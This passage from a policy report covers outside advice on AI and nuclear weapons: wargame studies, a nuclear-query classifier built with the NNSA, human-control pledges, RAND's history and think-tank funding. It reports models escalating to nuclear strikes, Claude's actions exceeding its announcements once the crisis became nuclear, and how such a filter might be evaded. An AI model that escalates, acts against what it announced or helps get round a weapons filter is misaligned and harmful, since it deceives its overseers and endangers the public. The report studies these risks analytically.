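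Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold on one of the six sides it played and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold on all eight sides and won six of its eight games. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth. Claude's actions mostly matched its announcements while the stakes were low, but went beyond them once the crisis became nuclear.

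Threats seldom worked, and the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action. None of the models chose any of the eight concession options, however badly it was losing. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

I find it less puzzling than he does. In the game, territory moves towards whichever side picks the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins outright. Strategic threats face some extra restrictions and fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the game has no civilian deaths, angry allies or elections. Conceding usually just makes a player lose faster. Some of the belligerence may come from the scoring rather than the models. The scoring can't explain all of it, because the three models behaved very differently under the same rules.

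Several other features limit what the percentages can tell an official. The numbers are small: if the 14 sides were independent samples, GPT-5.2's 64 per cent for tactical use would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 87 per cent, and Claude's 86 per cent with one from about 57 to 98. The ranking of the two could easily change in a larger tournament. Payne also concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so when a model in that role boasts of being unpredictable, it's partly reading its lines. (Each model played both leaders, and Payne found that their distinctive styles persisted.)

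Payne had no human players for comparison, so it is unclear whether the models behave as people would. He cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. He suggests that models may lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev. Alternatively, the taboo against nuclear use may be weaker in humans than it appears, because we have only seen crises that ended well. His experiment can't show which explanation is right.

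Payne's games don't show how an AI system would behave in a real command post either. As he says, nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A fielded tool would more likely summarise reports or suggest options to an officer, with different instructions and perhaps different training. The games do show that a model that looks restrained in one test can behave very differently when the same test has a deadline. A real missile warning leaves only minutes to respond, so an agency that tests a decision aid only in unhurried conditions before buying it won't know how the tool would behave under that pressure.

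### Testing in the weapons laboratories

Researchers can measure more directly whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the AI already exists and they can question it. But the weapons specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer can't explain in public why it is dangerous.

Since 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration. Government specialists test what nuclear information the company's models can provide, then turn their concerns into indicators they can share with Anthropic. The company uses these to build a classifier, a separate program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones, so that a student asking how a reactor works should get an answer but someone seeking help with a weapon should not.

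In August 2025 Anthropic announced that a classifier it had developed with the agency and the Energy Department's laboratories had reached 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. On a set of artificial conversations, it flagged 94.8 per cent of weapons queries and produced no false positives.

These are good results for a filter, but they don't measure how much a model would help a weapons programme. That would require comparing what people can do with and without the model, and any such results the laboratories hold aren't public. The test conversations were also invented, whereas a determined state would phrase its questions to avoid looking like the examples. Missing one weapons query in twenty also matters more if the person asking can try again.

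Even a result of no false alarms needs careful interpretation. If the test contained 100 harmless conversations, a filter with a 3 per cent false-alarm rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over a million harmless conversations, that rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms. The same reasoning applies to the 77 years without a nuclear war, except that a laboratory unsure of its result can write another thousand test conversations.

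## How advice reaches a decision

Anthropic could act quickly on the weapons specialists' advice because they were building the classifier together. Advice to a government rarely reaches a decision so directly. An official has to hear of a study, believe it and have the power to act on it, and by then several other people have usually recommended something similar. Advisers tend to remember the times when a decision matched their advice, and they have a reason to mention them when seeking the next contract or grant.

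### Four questions about influence

Anyone checking a claim of influence can ask:

1. Did the advice come before the decision?
2. Did the people who made the decision receive it?
3. Does the decision follow the advice in its content or, better still, in its wording?
4. Would they have decided the same thing anyway?

A historian can answer the first three questions from dates, distribution lists and drafts, if these survive. The fourth requires judging what would have happened without the advice. It helps to know whether others were pushing for the same decision and whether the decision-makers had their own reasons to take it.

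Specific details are better evidence of a group's influence on a law than broad ideas are. When ten groups have recommended "more human oversight", a law requiring it does not show which of them, if any, influenced it. But if the law repeats one group's unusual phrase or mistake, that group's draft was very probably the source.

Influence also comes in degrees. Ash Carter's 1991 study of Soviet nuclear weapons does well on the first three questions but less well on the fourth, because the senators already had a similar plan.

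### The bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help it choose sites for overseas bomber bases. RAND gave the question to Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, who became more interested in how many bombers would survive if the Soviet Union attacked first.

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) analysed the bomber force planned for 1956 to 1961. It examined how far a base would be from the targets, from good entry points into enemy defences, from its own supplies, and from the places where an enemy could launch an attack on it. A base close to the Soviet Union saves fuel, but Soviet bombers can reach it sooner. The team therefore considered all the costs together, including bombers that would be shot down by enemy fighters or destroyed on the ground. It preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and use overseas bases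 mainly as refuelling stops.

RAND issued the full report by Wohlstetter's team in April 1954, but by the usual account the Air Force had accepted its main recommendation the previous autumn. The team had given dozens of briefings by then. Someone who knew only the publication date would wrongly conclude that the decision came before the advice.

The Air Force paid for the study by Wohlstetter and colleagues and received its advice. The report's title pages list the Directorate of Development Planning, at Air Force headquarters, as the office that monitored the contract. The bombers, however, belonged to Strategic Air Command under General Curtis LeMay, which followed the study only in part. It came to depend less on keeping bombers overseas, but it also invested heavily in refuelling them in the air, which the RAND team had found more expensive than refuelling on the ground.

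RAND's case is weakest on the fourth question. LeMay already wanted bombers that could fight from American soil, and new long-range aircraft and tankers were making this easier. The Soviet Union also tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, shortly before the decision, which made crowded overseas airfields look worse to everyone. The historian Bruce Kuklick, in *Blind Oracles* (2006), doubts the influence of Cold War strategists in general. He argues that officials often used the strategists' ideas to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

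RAND gives a different account in a collection of essays on its work for the Air Force. It says that its findings sometimes challenged prevailing views and strained the partnership, which survived because the Air Force had learned to value independent opinion. That may be true, but the book was meant to express RAND's "pride in the past", and a story in which the Air Force resists good advice and then accepts it flatters both of them. The basing study probably changed how the Air Force thought about vulnerability more than where it based its bombers.

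The advice also held only for a limited time. In February 1954, two months before the full report, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) told their RAND colleagues in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles. RAND marked the paper for internal use only. Wohlstetter and Hoffman called their findings tentative, and the basing study covered only the years to 1961, so this isn't evidence that they misled the Air Force. But an office that relies on a study for decades should ask its authors how long they expect its conclusions to hold.

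### Locks on the weapons

In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (October 1958), Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. He also wanted more use of environmental sensors, which stop a warhead from firing unless they detect the conditions of a real launch or drop. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. These locks, called permissive action links, open only with a code.

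Iklé made his proposal more than three years before the decision, and the content of the decision fits it. It is much harder to show that anyone who made the decision had read his work. The public copy of his memorandum came from the Ronald Reagan Library, so someone in the government probably had it in the 1980s, but that was two decades too late to influence the decision. By then, Iklé was himself a senior Pentagon official.

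The locks also have a well-documented origin that doesn't depend on RAND. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases and were alarmed to find American bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, worked with engineers at Sandia on a lock that could prevent unauthorised use, and the committee took the problem to the new president.

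Iklé may still have influenced the engineers, since his memorandum was part of a wider discussion of accidents. But the evidence shows only that he proposed locks before Kennedy ordered them. Kennedy would probably have ordered them even without the memorandum.

RAND's effect on the public argument is easier to see. In *Accidental War*, written in the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller complained that the subject had no experts, only people who read newspapers and RAND reports "with more or less vivid imaginations". The military's safety techniques reassured some of these readers, while others pointed to 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear detonation. Neither side had much data, and both drew on RAND's reports. This gave RAND influence over the debate, which is different from influencing a decision such as whether to put locks on bombs.

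### The human-control commitment

The pledge that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons has a shorter history, and some of the people who wrote it have described how it came about. It exists in several versions with different commitments.

| Text | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy, which a later administration can replace |
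| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement without inspections |
| Defence authorisation act for 2025, section 1638 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions, the working of the weapons, and checks that orders are genuine | Statement of policy without penalties |

If the office uses software to summarise missile warnings, the 2022 review requires a human in the loop, because the software informs the president's decision. The statement with China does not mention such software.

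#### From a commission to the Nuclear Posture Review

The most important outside proposal came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 final report, the commission urged the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the statement included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic account of nuclear policy, and wanted Washington to press Russia and China for similar pledges.

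Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, was at the White House in mid-2021. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview with him and Pranay Vaddi, he recalls suggesting that the government rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found this strange and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. McGuire thinks the sentence got into the review almost because the officials had "bigger fish to fry".

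The 2022 review promised that a person would stay involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, says the promise appeared in a paragraph on unintended escalation and was the first such official policy among the five recognised nuclear weapons states.

The commission has a good claim to have influenced the review, because its report came first, the review used the vehicle it had suggested, and a White House official who pushed the idea knew its work. But McGuire doesn't say that the report prompted him, and Vaddi says think tanks and academics had been discussing the subject for years. RAND's 2017 workshops, for example, had included officials from the State Department's arms control bureau. CNA has a weaker claim, because it published its study for that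 bureau about six months after the review, although the bureau may have seen drafts.

The commission's case is also stronger than RAND's on the fourth question. Strategic Air Command had its own reasons to bring its bombers home, but according to McGuire, the Pentagon saw no need for a sentence about AI. Without an outside proposal and someone inside government to push for it, the review would probably have left AI out. Both men worked for the administration they describe, and McGuire gives himself a leading role. Still, an official trying to impress people would be unlikely to invent the detail that the Pentagon was paying little attention.

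Adopting the sentence also didn't require the Pentagon to cancel a programme or change a procedure that it valued, because the United States already left the decision to the president. The commission's success is therefore a poor guide to how the same officials would respond to a proposal that required them to give something up.

McGuire also objects when people shorten the proposal to "no AI in NC3", a common misreading. He calls them "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning and detection. An adviser whose recommendation depends on a qualification should assume that people will drop the qualification when they repeat the recommendation.

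#### The statement with China

According to Vaddi, Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge later in 2022, and the United States then worked for a couple of years to get one from China. Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement in November 2024. Vaddi describes it as simpler and less expansive than the American sentence and wouldn't call it an agreement. But the two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which he considers a win by the standards of arms control with China.

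RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) nevertheless describes the statement as a "leader-level agreement", though "modest in scope". Vaddi's description is safer, because an official who reads "agreement" may expect agreed definitions and some way to check compliance, and the statement has neither. Vaddi says outsiders who want to give it substance have to find out how each military is bringing AI into its forces, which both keep secret.

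The commission had again recommended a step before American officials took it, in this case seeking pledges from China and Russia. But the officials also had other reasons to seek them. A government that has just made a promise naturally wants its rivals to match it. The two presidents were also holding their last meeting before Biden left office, and an uncontroversial statement was useful to both. It is unknown how much any outside proposal mattered in Beijing.

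#### The defence authorisation acts

Section 1638 of the annual defence authorisation act for the 2025 financial year, which Biden signed in December 2024, contains a "sense of Congress", meaning an opinion, and a statement of policy. According to *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the policy is that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards and that presidential decisions on nuclear use should still require positive human actions. Congress also endorsed careful use of AI in early warning, strategic communications and weapons modelling.

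The advocacy group Encode says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "helped develop key aspects" of the section with the offices of the armed services committees, and led a coalition of former defence officials, AI safety researchers and arms control experts. It names Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs as the section's champions in Congress.

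Encode plausibly had contact with the committees, but it gives no draft to compare with the law. Markey and Lieu didn't need Encode to interest them in the subject, since in April 2023 they had introduced a bill to forbid federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control. Encode may have helped find wording that the committees would accept, though the wording they accepted is much weaker than a ban on spending. Encode overstates the policy's effect when it says the policy "ensures" human control, because the section has no penalties. The 2022 review had also already set such a policy, though not in law.

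The next act, for the 2026 financial year, became law on 18 December 2025, and its AI provisions covered different subjects. The Institute for Law & AI highlights section 1535, which requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, along with a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, the National Nuclear Security Administration may support AI research outside the Department of Energy only if it recovers the full cost and its nuclear work doesn't suffer. Congress set these conditions to prevent mission creep, and they may limit how much the weapons laboratories can advise other agencies on AI.

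The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers missile numbers, a new sea-launched cruise missile and a programme to develop warheads faster, but does not mention AI in nuclear decisions. The overview is selective, so the omission is only weak evidence that Congress left the 2025 policy unchanged.

Congress returned to the issue of human judgement in 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill for the 2027 financial year with rules for military AI and autonomous weapons. The rules emphasise human judgement and responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Much of the text follows language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's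 *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). The two chambers then still had to agree on a common text, and such provisions often change or disappear in those negotiations.

### The routes from adviser to official

*Briefings* are the main route for an FFRDC. The analyst can show classified material, take questions and adjust the argument between meetings. On 10 February 1961, weeks after Robert McNamara became secretary of defense, RAND's William Kaufmann briefed him on counterforce, the idea of aiming nuclear weapons at an enemy's forces and sparing its cities. Alain Enthoven and Charles Hitch, two economists who had come to the Pentagon from RAND, arranged the meeting, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare. The idea was new to McNamara, but a visit to Strategic Air Command had already left him determined to change the war plan. He argued for counterforce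 publicly in 1962 and moved away from it later in the decade, so even a well-timed briefing didn't settle the policy for long.

Briefings leave little for outsiders to check, whereas testimony to Congress is usually public and dated. Testimony is therefore good evidence that lawmakers received the advice, but poor evidence that they needed it. Committees choose their witnesses, and a chair who has already decided can invite an expert who agrees.

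Lawmakers can compare an outside expert's testimony with what officials tell them, but this has become harder. Axios' *Hegseth* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, and his deputy required Pentagon staff to get approval before sharing any information with Congress. The Pentagon called this a "pragmatic step" to review its own procedures. If officials say less, outside witnesses will have more weight, even on questions that officials know more about.

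*Draft text* suits advocacy groups better than research centres, because federal contract money can't pay for lobbying. A group sends a committee's staff a paragraph they can put in a bill, often the annual defence act (NDAA), because it nearly always passes. In a typical list of successes, *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, ARI says it "helped shape" section 1626 of the Senate bill and section 235 of the House bill, ideas from which were combined in one provision of the 2026 act. That may be true, but such lists seldom include the paragraphs that nobody used. A dated draft published before the committee's text would be far better evidence of a group's influence.

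*Track-two dialogues* are talks between non-officials of different countries that are meant to inform their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began such talks on AI and national security in 2019. Participants can try out an idea that no government is ready to propose, and officials can disown it if it is poorly received. A retired general might ask how the other side would respond if warning software failed, and report the answer to former colleagues.

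The RAND paper on US-China incentives shows what the two sides could usefully discuss. It identifies reasons to cooperate on preventing non-experts from building weapons of mass destruction and on controlling AI systems that act on their own. It predicts competition and possibly conflict over unexpected decisive weapons, such as a missile defence that cancels a rival's nuclear deterrent. It suggests building on the 2024 statement by looking for ways to stop AI systems from causing accidental escalation.

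These talks are useful because they are private, but their privacy makes their influence nearly impossible to establish. Participants usually promise not to quote one another, and a government that adopts an idea from a private meeting has no reason to say so. Vaddi credits the 2024 statement to two years of work by the American government. Unofficial talks may have helped, but the public evidence doesn't show that they did.

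*People* carry advice when they change jobs. Vaddi went from the National Security Council to a policy role at Sandia and to MIT. Iklé went the other way, from RAND to the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1970s and then to the Pentagon's top policy post under Reagan. Someone who has drafted a posture review knows how late a sentence can still go in and which office will object, which few academics know. (Donors pay for some of these moves, and that raises a separate question about independence.)

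A former official may also be slow to see faults in a policy he helped make. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that he was speaking for himself and not for Sandia or the government, but that doesn't make him a detached judge of the 2024 statement. His involvement makes his account valuable, and it is also why a commissioning office should ask someone else to evaluate the result.

### When the channels close

Hegseth has restricted several of these routes since 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a yearly gathering of officials and experts, and began reviewing its participation in every think-tank event. Bertuca's *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (2025) quoted the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it didn't want to lend its "name and credibility" to organisations opposed to the administration's values. By the end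 of the month the Pentagon had suspended all attendance. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025) interpreted this as a signal that the administration would treat outside experts with suspicion.

On 15 September 2025 Hegseth replaced the suspension with standing rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes a framework broad enough for the Pentagon to refuse almost any invitation, for instance if it decides that an organisation has not shown "professionalism". But the rules also commit the department to meeting institutions with different views. Hegseth had complained that earlier engagements favoured certain types of institution. The complaint has some merit, because an official who speaks at the same few forums every year will hear much the same advice.

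Whether the new rules widen the range of outside advice depends on which invitations the Pentagon accepts. The Takshashila Institution's *The Pentagon’s Think Tank Ban Marks a Restructure, not a Severance* argues that the administration was redistributing influence among think tanks and did not intend to end it. If so, the change will affect the organisations that lost access far more than it affects the total amount of outside advice.

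On 6 February 2026 Hegseth extended the restrictions to universities, ending graduate programmes and fellowships for active-duty personnel at Harvard from the coming academic year. In his memorandum, *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* (Department of War, 2026), he accused Harvard's faculty of bias against the military and said that universities too often taught personnel "what to think not how to think". Three weeks later he cancelled fellowships at Yale, Princeton, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and others. The American Council on Education's *Military Education Partnerships Under Review* (2026) puts the cuts at about 100 fellowships, including some at leading think tanks. The news site NOTUS lists Brookings, New America and the Council on Foreign Relations among these think tanks.

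These fellowships can take years to affect decisions. A colonel spends a year among researchers and may run a programme or command a force several years later, still knowing whom to call about a technical problem. Researchers told NOTUS that ending the fellowships would cut the military off from work on AI, one of its own priorities. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center is at Carnegie Mellon (Ma, 2026, *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools*). But Hegseth's list of possible new partners includes the University of Nebraska, which runs Strategic Command's research centre, so some officers may end up closer to nuclear work than they would have been at Yale.

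The restrictions on events were still in force in November 2026. According to ABC News' *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* (2026), they kept Pentagon officials away from that month's Halifax International Security Forum in Canada, which earlier defence secretaries had attended. Hegseth had also just signed a classified memorandum on relations with Canada. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the memorandum limited some social engagements and included a request that people get permission before think-tank events. He said he expected no real change from the previous year or so. Slayton (2026) reports in *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops* that Parnell said intelligence cooperation and the joint air defence command would continue.

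The Pentagon still has access to outside analysis of AI and nuclear weapons. People from government attended the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, and offices can still commission studies. The rules most affect think tanks and university centres without contracts, which depend on meeting officials informally. An FFRDC can brief its sponsor without events like Aspen, as long as the sponsor's office exists.

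The Office of Net Assessment compared the long-term military strengths of the United States and its rivals. Andrew Marshall, another former RAND analyst, ran it from 1973 until 2015. On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered its closure, reassigned its staff and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025).

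According to CNAS (2025), which argues for reversing the decision, the office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. That budget is between half and two-thirds of what Christian Ruhl estimated all private donors together would give to nuclear security each year after MacArthur left. The office covered much more than nuclear weapons, but it could fund research on questions that nobody running a weapons programme wanted to ask. Its critics included Senator Charles Grassley, who had complained for years that it spent money on outside studies of doubtful value and supervised them poorly.

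The Pentagon said from the start that it would rebuild the Office of Net Assessment around its own priorities, according to *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025). Hegseth had restored and downgraded the office, according to the headline of a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025 cited in the encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*. Yet *Key Officials* (2026), a Department of Defense list from June 2026, puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both can be correct if the office came back without a director of the old rank. A smaller office further from the secretary could still commission good studies, but it would have more trouble getting him to read one he hadn't asked for.

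FFRDCs are also exposed to such cuts. When Hegseth reduced the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 2025, the Institute for Defense Analyses lost all its tasks for that office and faced layoffs, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The institute still had its sponsoring agreement, its clearances and its analysts' years of experience with test data, but it no longer had a client for that work.

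## Keeping advice independent of those who pay

Any adviser can lose a client, as the Institute for Defense Analyses did in 2025. An analyst who concludes that a client's new warning software is dangerous may worry about the next contract, and one who disappoints a donor may worry about the next grant. The FAR requires FFRDCs to be objective and independent, but a rule can't remove that worry, so advisers and agencies also rely on several other safeguards between the first conversation about a study and its publication.

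### From the question to the published report

Funders have the most influence at the start, because they usually choose the question. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. No law gives analysts a say in what a client asks, but they can still negotiate the wording. For example, a client who assumes that faster is better might ask how software can speed up missile warning. Analysts could suggest asking whether software should summarise missile warnings, which would allow them to answer no. A reader can see the final question in the report but seldom learns who wrote it or what it replaced.

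The adviser then checks for conflicts of interest. RAND's *Research Integrity* lists staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure. These are mostly RAND's own rules, though the FAR adds requirements for FFRDCs. For health research, a federal regulation requires institutions that take Public Health Service money to have procedures for finding and managing researchers' financial conflicts. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* implements that regulation. A RAND analyst whose writing on AI is funded by a donor has only RAND's own policy to follow.

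Gift terms are private unless the donor or recipient publishes them. Open Philanthropy published the terms of two gifts to RAND. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). He put the money into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. In October Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million on the same terms, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists RAND's graduate school and a new China centre as additional uses.

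Such gifts place few formal conditions on RAND, but a donor has little need for conditions when it already trusts the person spending the money. When Open Philanthropy (2024) gave another $2.5 million, it said it was impressed by Matheny's past work and counted the gift as part of its own work on risks from advanced AI.

Peer review is also a rule that the organisations set for themselves. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* apply at the start of a project, during it and when the product is ready for review. RAND says that experts from inside and outside the organisation review its research. Reviewers can catch a wrong calculation or an ignored counterargument, but they are badly placed to object that the study should have asked a different question, because the client has already paid for this one. An outside reviewer is usually more independent than a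 colleague who depends on the same clients, but the outsider may depend on the same donor. Readers rarely see the reviewers' objections.

Pentagon officials may review work the Pentagon paid for before it is released. The security part of this review is backed by law, and an analyst who publishes classified facts can go to prison. Some Pentagon contracts also require approval before a contractor releases unclassified material, and reviewers consider policy as well as secrecy. An official could use this process to delay an embarrassing report, and outsiders would struggle to tell such a delay from ordinary slowness. The public record doesn't show, for example, whether clearance contributed to the long delay before CNA's study appeared.

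The right to publish depends on the contract. RAND's policy favours open publication, and RAND offers all its "unrestricted" reports free, but readers can't tell how many reports clients have restricted. A university centre can turn down a contract that gives the funder a veto over publication, but an FFRDC would find it much harder to refuse its sponsor.

The last safeguard is naming the funder, which RAND does in its published research. Many think tanks don't, and no general federal law requires them to. But foundations usually ask grant applicants about their other sources of support, according to Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years at the conservative Bradley Foundation and spoke at the Quincy Institute's panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025). He and his colleagues mostly used the answers for reassurance, since a grant looked safer if a respected foundation was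 already funding the applicant, but sometimes a name made them ask more questions. Hartmann thinks readers should treat funding as lawyers treat evidence that is relevant but doesn't decide the case.

| Safeguard | What it rests on | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Contract or grant | The final question |
| Conflict-of-interest checks | FAR for FFRDCs, federal regulation for health research, otherwise house rules | The policy, seldom a particular decision |
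| Gift terms | Agreement with the donor | Whatever either side publishes |
| Peer review | House rules | That a review took place |
| Security review | Law | Almost nothing |
| Approval to release unclassified work | Contract and agency rules | Almost nothing |
| Right to publish | Contract and house rules | What came out, not what didn't |
| Naming the funder | Mostly house rules | The name, less often the amount |

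### The surrender study of 1958

None of these safeguards protects an adviser from Congress. In August 1958 the St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported that the Pentagon was paying for research on when the United States should surrender in a nuclear war. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, put the article into the Congressional Record. According to *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004), Symington wanted to show that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defences, and he cared little about the surrender studies themselves.

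Most of the blame fell on *Strategic Surrender*, Paul Kecskemeti's RAND history of victory and defeat from the end of the First World War. Kecskemeti started it under President Truman and finished it only in 1958 because he worked on it part-time. In a closing chapter he argued that the threat of nuclear attack might, in some conditions, be enough to make a nation surrender, and he asked Americans to reconsider their dislike of compromise.

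The newspaper story had also covered a civil defence study for the Army and a study of survival and surrender by an agency it didn't name. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More About Strategic Surrender* explains that many people mistook Kecskemeti's book for the unnamed agency's study, probably because of the book's title, so RAND was blamed for another organisation's research.

Senator Richard Russell of Georgia responded with an amendment to a spending bill that barred the use of federal money to study when or how the United States should surrender to a foreign power. It also stopped the pay of any official who commissioned such a study. The Republican leader, William Knowland, told the Senate that no such study existed, and the White House called the matter ridiculous. Senator Richard Neuberger asked whether Congress would also legislate against a newspaper story that the president planned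 to paint the White House green. Senator Styles Bridges still wanted any government employee who took part in such a study "promptly discharged".

Several senators disliked the amendment but felt they could not safely oppose it, because voting against it would look like support for surrender. It passed by 88 votes to 2, though Time magazine called the subject "the year's silliest issue".

The affair is good evidence that politicians will punish research on a topic without reading the study, since their words and votes are on record. There is much less evidence that it changed later research. *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* compares the resulting law to the Logan Act, an old statute known mainly for going unused, and RAND went on advising the government about nuclear war. Still, an official who could lose his salary has a reason to keep the word "surrender" out of a contract. Officials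 may also have avoided proposing studies of how to end a nuclear war on terms short of victory, because that topic is close to the forbidden one, but there is no way to count proposals that were never written.

Elected representatives such as Russell are entitled to decide what public money pays for, which is why no contract clause could have protected Kecskemeti. But Congress banned research on a question that a president might badly need answered in a nuclear crisis. The Pentagon's restrictions on think-tank events since 2025 are milder, because they penalise organisations for their values without forbidding a subject.

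### Self-censorship and the choice of topic

Most pressure from funders never makes the news. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) investigated whether think tanks take money from organisations with a stake in nuclear weapons, and how that money affects their research.

The researchers started from a 2017 world ranking and took the top 40 think tanks in foreign policy and the top 40 in defence. Many appeared on both lists, which left 53. They dropped seven that published too little about their funding, as well as Transparency International, because it works on corruption. They searched the donor lists of the remaining 45 for companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, and for 39 governments whose security strategies rely on nuclear deterrence, including every NATO member at the time.

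The paper found company money at 58 per cent of the 45 think tanks, government money at 91 per cent and both at 56 per cent. It concluded that all 45 took money from at least one of these sources, but the published percentages account for 93 per cent (58 + 91 − 56), or about 42 think tanks. The other three may be among the nine that were formally part of, or linked to, one of the governments. The abstract's phrase "effectively all" is safer than "all".

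Their broad definition also makes a high figure almost inevitable. A small grant from the Danish foreign ministry for work on fisheries would count because Denmark is in NATO, and the donor lists didn't show which money was for nuclear research. The count therefore shows that ties to such funders are normal, but not that think tanks depend on them.

They relied on 13 interviews from 2020 and 2021 to assess the effects of the money. Nine were with current or former think-tank staff, and four were with grant managers, who had worked for two governments, a defence contractor and a foundation.

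Direct censorship was rare, but it did happen. One senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled their project, reportedly under pressure from the main funder. Another analyst had worked at a think tank that closed when a government under the American nuclear umbrella withdrew its grants. The analyst thought the government did this because the think tank had criticised deterrence.

Self-censorship was much more common, and all but one or two of the analysts admitted to it. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one answered "all the time". The defence contractor's grant manager said the company hoped its grants would make recipients hesitate to contradict its interests.

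Egeland and Pelopidas believe a third effect, which they call perspective filtering, matters most. Funders tend to support people who already agree with them, and those people may sincerely believe everything they write. Pelopidas told the Quincy Institute panel that the money may have had an effect even when an analyst is sincere, because it may be why that analyst got the job.

Thirteen interviews can show that these things happen and how they happen, but not how often. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and some joined because others had suggested them, which can lead from one critic to the next. The account of the cancelled project comes only from the analyst. Egeland and Pelopidas also didn't compare reports from think tanks that take more and less of this money, the obvious way to find out whether the conclusions differ. They left out money from supporters of disarmament,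 which they thought was tiny by comparison.

The researchers are careful about most of this and claim only to have shown that their hypothesis is plausible. But they also advise regarding think tanks that receive large donations of this kind as public relations operations, which goes well beyond what 13 people told them.

The strongest example in their paper comes from historians. In the 1980s, before scientists had settled whether smoke from burning cities might cause a nuclear winter by cooling the climate, NATO administrators agreed to hold up money for studies of the subject and took it off their list of research worth supporting. NATO prevented the research from starting, so no analyst had to soften a conclusion.

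The Stanton Foundation, which pays for fellowships in nuclear security, aims to support young researchers without promoting a policy of its own, according to the Wilson Center's summary of an interview. It chooses institutions with enough senior experts to teach the fellows. Relying on established experts can still limit the views that fellows encounter, though this is true of almost any training programme.

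### Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND

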